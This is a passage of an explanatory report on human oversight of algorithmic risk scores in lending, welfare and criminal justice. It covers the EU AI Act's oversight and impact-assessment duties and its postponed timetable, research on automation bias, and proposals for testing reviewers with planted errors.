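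### The impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* shows that the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer, such as a private bank, that uses AI to score individuals' credit.

The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

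If the Dutch tax authority had honestly carried out such an assessment of its childcare benefit model, it would have had to record that officials checked high-scoring families without seeing the reasons for the score. It would also have had to consider what the "all or nothing" repayment rule could do to a family the model had flagged by mistake. An assessment does not oblige anyone to notice such problems, but it makes them harder to overlook.

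A 2026 change to EU law lets deployers refer to or copy from their data protection impact assessment under the GDPR where it already covers part of the assessment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could narrow the exercise to data protection risks. That danger is greater for a bank that has only checked whether it stores data securely than for one that has also examined wrongful refusals and discrimination, which the GDPR assessment should cover where such risks arise.

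### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply to scoring tools from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for the scoring tools in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
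| The same rules for older tools intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| The same rules for private companies' older tools | Only after a significant change to the tool's design |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay by pointing out that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. It leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

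The treatment of older tools could matter more than the delay. If a company lawfully puts a credit model on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the model until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, later copies of the same type and model get the same treatment, so the company could keep selling the model to new lenders. The law does not specify whether refitting a model's weights to recent loans counts as a significant change. If it does, most lenders will come under the rules fairly soon, because credit models need regular updating. If not, a lender could keep refitting an old design for many years without coming under the rules.

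The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until December 2027, this is the only duty in the Act that directly concerns the skills of a loan officer who uses a credit score. Article 26 will then require the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

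### Banks, guidelines and standards

Banks already had rules about their models before the AI Act. In its 2020 guidelines on lending, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes much of the detailed rulebook for banks, expects banks to understand the limitations of automated credit models and to have procedures for overriding them. In November 2025 the EBA compared the AI Act with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although banks would have to do some work to fit the two sets of rules together.

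The AI Act avoids some duplication for banks. A bank that complies with EU rules on internal governance automatically meets the Act's general duty to monitor a high-risk system, and it can keep the system's logs with its other regulatory records. Complying with those rules does not satisfy the Act's separate duty to assign competent overseers.

Meeting the older rules may not be enough in substance either. Much of banking law aims to stop banks losing money, whereas Article 14 also aims to protect the applicant's fundamental rights. A model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood could cost the bank very little and still violate their rights. A bank that reviews overrides only for their effect on defaults would miss this problem.

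There is still no guidance on what oversight must look like. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, covers only which systems are high-risk. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A Commission document lists further guidelines in preparation on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, along with a template for the impact assessment.

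Technical standards matter more to providers than guidelines do. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has requested and officially published, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and the Omnibus cites the delay in producing them as a main reason for the new timetable. Corrêa and colleagues mention that the International Organization for Standardization is also preparing guidelines on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for organisations of all types. Following those guidelines would not by itself give a provider the same presumption of compliance.

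### Can anyone verify awareness of automation bias?

A regulator would find it hard to check whether a lender's reviewers are "aware" of automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that a provider could claim to have created it by adding a sentence to the manual. They also doubt that anyone could usually prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. No one can tell from one refusal whether the officer deferred to the score or reached the same view from the file, and re-creating the office as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

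Their deeper objection is that a biased decision departs from the right one, and people often disagree about what the right one is. They discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's standard. The person overseeing the tool may still think the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the selection, she may be biased towards the tool, or she may disagree with the provider about fairness. The problem is worse in court, because there is no right answer outside the legal process to check a judge's decision against, and an appeal only produces another legal decision.

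The Act also mentions reviewers who trust a system too much but not those who trust it too little, as the banking and personnel professionals did in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider could try to comply by encouraging reviewers to reject more recommendations. Applicants whom the tool had rightly favoured would then be among those harmed.

The best reply rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not done enough. On this reading, a regulator can examine whether the whole arrangement makes overreliance likely, without having to establish what an officer was thinking. Experts can also look for signs of inattention in the logs, such as hundreds of refusals a few seconds apart. A provider has good reason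 to check, because it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its obligations (the cap is lower for smaller companies).

A lender can also build on the EDPS's idea of planted applications, which have undisputed right answers. Suppose it prepares 100 applications that each list the same debt twice, from applicants who clearly qualify once an officer removes the duplicate. It randomly assigns half its officers to see the files alone and the other half to see them with a risk score inflated by the duplicate. If the first group wrongly refuses 30% of the applicants and the second group 55%, the score has caused 25 extra mistakes per 100 files. This measures overreliance without needing a theory of fairness or waiting to see who repays. The lender should run the same test with correct scores, to avoid rewarding officers who reject every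 score.

This reply works better for lending and benefits than for courts. Whether a debt was counted twice or a payslip was misread has a correct answer, and a court could test in the same way whether judges notice another person's conviction in a defendant's record. But this kind of test cannot establish whether a judge gave too much weight to an accurate score when she detained a defendant, because that depends partly on how much risk the public should accept to protect his liberty.

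It also does little to help an individual applicant, because a test of the whole office cannot show why her own officer refused her. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is, for now, the only practical way to prove automation bias in a legal case.

The Act does not expressly require providers or deployers to run such an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, which would oblige providers to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose that cost for every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

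## Is a requirement of human review a real safeguard?

Most of these laws assume that a reviewer can tell when a score is wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that this assumption is mistaken. The documents include laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

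### Green's argument

Green, who also ran the experiments with Chen on online volunteers, reasons in four steps:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do this job.
3. The condition therefore reassures legislators and the public without removing the errors, and agencies go on using tools that they should have repaired or dropped.
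4. When a tool does harm, the blame lands on the employee who handled the case, while the vendor that built the tool and the managers who bought it escape.

In most of the article, Green argues that people cannot do the job. Policies that call for meaningful involvement usually require reviewers to be able to override the tool, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant facts themselves. Green replies that judges can already override tools and tend to do it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong predictions more, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. He sees a deeper problem in that agencies usually buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

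*Loomis* has a similar problem, in his view. If a score may only confirm a sentence that the judge would have given anyway, there is no point in showing it to her. If the court wants scores to improve sentences, they have to change some of them. (The contradiction is milder than Green suggests, since the court did let scores influence the conditions of supervision.)

### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

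In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county would remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

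A glitch then gave the model wrong data about some families, often a zero in place of a record. Doing this on purpose would have been unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to find out whether workers noticed. They recalculated each score from the correct data and compared it with the score the worker saw. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right.

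When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations also supported the workers' choices. In the same band, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

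Families with scores that were too high got less protection. Workers resisted the wrong label to some extent, but they still investigated 57% of the cases marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked mandatory. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that workers discounted overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could open the county's records and see a family's correct history. The workers had also learnt the job without a score, and staff hired later might not do as well. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that the model would not have produced from the correct data, so the workers were doing roughly what the loan officer does when he reads the bank's letter. It is much harder to see that a score based on a correct record will turn out to be wrong, and the study does not test whether the workers could do that.

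Green mentions the Allegheny result but counters it with evidence that wrong algorithmic advice makes experts' judgments worse. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Reviewers can catch wrong facts if they can see the right ones, but there is much less evidence that they catch wrong predictions. In the mid-Atlantic city, nine in ten judges chose whom to release less accurately than the tool would have. Green also says that US judges frequently override recommendations to release, but this isn't true everywhere. Bail judges in that city and in Dane County overrode harsh recommendations more than four times as often as lenient ones.

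### Do reviewers make bad tools look safe?

Officials use human review to defend their tools. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that sorts job seekers, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. *Loomis* is a clearer case, because the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS and then allowed it on condition that judges use their discretion.

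It is less clear that officials would have dropped these tools if they had had no reviewer to point to. Australia took officers out of the process when it introduced Robodebt, and still used an unlawful method for years. Removing reviewers therefore does not necessarily make a government examine its software more closely.

Green recommends changing a tool that ignores important facts, or no longer using it. This is good advice if the missing fact is a common one, such as income. But no lender can create a field for everything a bank might say in a letter, so even a good tool will miss things that a human reviewer could read.

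### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

Green, citing Elish's work, gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated properly, but he had not chosen to buy a tool with that error rate.

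The loan officer with 200 refusals a day is in a similar position. If a refusal proves discriminatory, the lender can say that he approved it, although his managers chose the model, the cut-off and the 2.4 minutes he has for each file. Judges fit the pattern less well because they have real power over the outcome. Blame can even move from the judge to the tool, and Albright uses this to explain why Kentucky judges released more people once an official recommendation supported doing so.

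People without a real choice may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If reviewers of risk scores react the same way, they could take the blame for harm they felt little responsibility for preventing.

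Green thinks human oversight would shift blame away from vendors and managers even if reviewers did their job well. Whether blame shifts depends on the rest of the law. Under the AI Act, for example, a regulator can fine a provider regardless of what the overseer did.

### Individual treatment, reasons and appeals

Another argument for human review does not depend on accuracy. According to Green's summary, Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that individual justice requires human judgment in decisions that involve ethics and context. A person can ask whether the car-loan applicant's late payment should count against her at all, while a model treats her as one of many people with the same late payment, card use and length of credit history.

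Binns's argument is stronger for sentencing than for lending. When a judge decides how much a defendant's youth should reduce his sentence, she is weighing aims against each other, and no later event will prove her right or wrong. A loan officer is mostly estimating whether someone will repay. In both settings, the argument supports review by someone who considers the individual case, which an officer with no time to open the file cannot do. Discretion can also produce unequal treatment, as in the Virginia courts where judges made exceptions more readily for high-scoring white defendants than for high-scoring Black defendants.

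A person can give reasons and answer for them. If an officer writes "refused because of the late payment in March", the applicant knows what to disprove, and whoever hears her appeal can check whether the officer was right. Software can produce an explanation too, but a person still has to consider her reply and have the power to act on it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that requiring reviewers to give reasons could make them more attentive, but that if they have to file a report only when they override a recommendation, they may let a wrong one stand. An office could reduce this incentive by also requiring reasons for a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accept.

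### What effective oversight would need

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask when a person can do that. They arrive at four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change the outcome | Robodebt, unless the agency had let officers reject an income average |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the case, the tool and the possible remedies | Dutch benefit officials who could not see the reasons for a high score |
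| Self-control | The reviewer can pay attention and carry out a decision | A loan officer too tired to read his last 50 files |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk | Car-loan underwriters who used their discretion to win customers |

On this account, a person with enough power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This also explains why a moral crumple zone is unfair, since the organisation blames someone who lacked the power or knowledge needed to be responsible.

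Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet for risk scores. More authority or time could help a judge notice that a conviction in a file belongs to someone else, but it would not help the judge tell which of nine defendants flagged for violence will be violent.

The EDPS (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Under this definition, an organisation has to measure whether its reviewers improve outcomes, and cannot rely only on giving them the right powers and training.

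### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose measuring error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes between *sensitivity* (how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones) and *response bias* (how readily the reviewer objects when something looks wrong).

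Suppose a lender gives three loan officers the same 200 test files. The recommendation is wrong in 40 of them because the lender has planted errors, and right in the other 160. A *hit* is a wrong recommendation that the officer rejects, and a *false alarm* is a right one that the officer rejects. With invented results:

| Officer | Hits | False alarms | Share of all files rejected | Sensitivity |
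|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 20% | 1.5 |
| David | 34 of 40 (85%) | 50 of 160 (31%) | 42% | 1.5 |
| Maria | 8 of 40 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 20% | 0 |

The usual formula for sensitivity is:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For Anna, this gives 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

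Anna and Maria override the tool equally often, but Maria's overrides are no better than random. David catches more errors than Anna only because he overrides more readily. A lender that looked only at how many errors each officer caught would pick David, even though his final decisions are right in 72% of files, compared with 84% for Anna and 80% for the tool alone.

Real errors may be much rarer than planted ones. If the tool were wrong in 50 of every 1,000 files, Anna would correct 30 errors and overturn 95 right answers. If she became more cautious and rejected only 1% of right recommendations, without getting better at telling right from wrong ones, she would catch about 11 of the 50 errors and overturn nine or ten right answers. A fairly skilled reviewer may therefore add almost nothing to a very accurate tool if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. She would be more useful if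 her objection sent the file to someone for a closer look instead of reversing the result.

Langer and colleagues point out that the lender must choose a standard of fairness before it can test for unfairness in the same way. A low score is also not necessarily the officer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that a badly designed screen or too little time can stop people noticing the relevant cues.

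### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) gives police, courts and prisons a voluntary procedure for deciding whether to use an AI tool. A task force chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, wrote it. The paper defines meaningful human oversight to include access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability.

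Agencies should not use a system that makes decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, or one that impairs a person's right to contest a decision, unless they can fix the problem. Any tool that influences bail, sentencing or parole counts as a substantial risk. If such a tool offers little benefit, the advice is to "generally avoid" it. If the benefit is greater, the agency should get independent validation, compare the tool with non-AI alternatives, and run a pilot that ends in a formal decision to go ahead or stop. It should then record every override and the reason for it, publish how often staff override the tool, and reassess the tool every year. People affected should be able to find out how AI was used in their case, challenge the decision and present new information.

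This largely answers Green's objections, because the agency has to justify the tool itself and cannot simply appoint a reviewer. The pilot still leaves a gap, since the agency sets its own criteria for success and the guide does not specifically require a test of whether staff notice wrong scores. A court could approve a tool because it speeds up hearings, without learning how well its judges catch errors. Planting errors in practice files would test this with fairly little extra work.

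The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the procedure to three hypothetical uses, including prisoner classification. Real agencies may struggle to follow the procedure. According to *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), a Stanford Law School report, thousands of under-resourced police departments, courts and probation offices lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools rigorously, while vendors market to them directly.

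### The policy options

| Option | Who favours it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before deployment that oversight works | Green; the Council on Criminal Justice wants a pilot | Trials, expert staff and delay |
| Review by selected, skilled people | Sterz and colleagues stress expertise and training | Finding, testing and keeping good reviewers |
| Automation with appeal | UK law allows it for most decisions | Mistakes stand unless people complain |
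| Audit of overrides | Council on Criminal Justice and Green | Record-keeping, and some overrides leave no record |
| Not using the tool | Green, for untrustworthy tools or uses that violate rights | Any improvement the tool would have brought |

Green proposes that agencies test a tool on laypeople and then on practitioners before deploying it, and keep monitoring it afterward. The public or an elected body would have to approve an agency's written case for the tool before the agency could use it. He suggests copying Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

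A short trial can give the wrong answer, because people change how they use a tool over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. Suppose caseworkers make 20 mistakes per 100 files without a tool, 15 when they first use it and 22 after six months, once they have stopped checking. A one-week trial would show five fewer mistakes but miss the seven that habituation later adds, which leave caseworkers making more mistakes than they did without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the tool at different times for different people, which also shows whether their unaided skills have declined.

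Experiments that test human oversight are expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that such experiments need specialists in research on human behaviour, and that results from one office may not apply to another. An agency might also have to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Checklists cost much less, but an office can tick "staff have received training" without knowing whether the training worked. One compromise is to begin with a checklist and run an experiment if the answers leave doubt.

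A lender could use the planted-error test to find officers like Anna and send them the difficult files, though it would need many test files for each officer. Courts would find this harder because they cannot easily reassign cases based on a judge's record.

**Automation with appeal** costs the organisation little because most people never appeal. Suppose software wrongly refuses loans to 50 applicants, ten of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the mistakes in those ten cases. Six people then get their loans and 44 do not. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm. He would still leave most of the work to software if the tool is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

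Audits of override records can show whether staff make exceptions more often for one racial group than another, but they miss overreliance unless the auditor also checks the recommendations that staff accepted. They can also miss cases where officers influence the result before there is a recommendation to override. Riley found that some officers do this, based on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial work. Virginia's tool, for example, asks whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he did not care whether the job was on the books as long as it occupied the person's time. His reading may well be fairer, but it changes the score without being recorded as an override.

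Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy. He would also ban some uses outright, however accurate the tool or careful the reviewer. Rejecting a tool can do considerable harm if people decide badly without it, as the New York bail judges did when they released high-risk defendants while jailing safer ones. But agencies can also improve their decisions without a tool, and the Council on Criminal Justice tells them to consider policy changes, training and more resources before they buy one.
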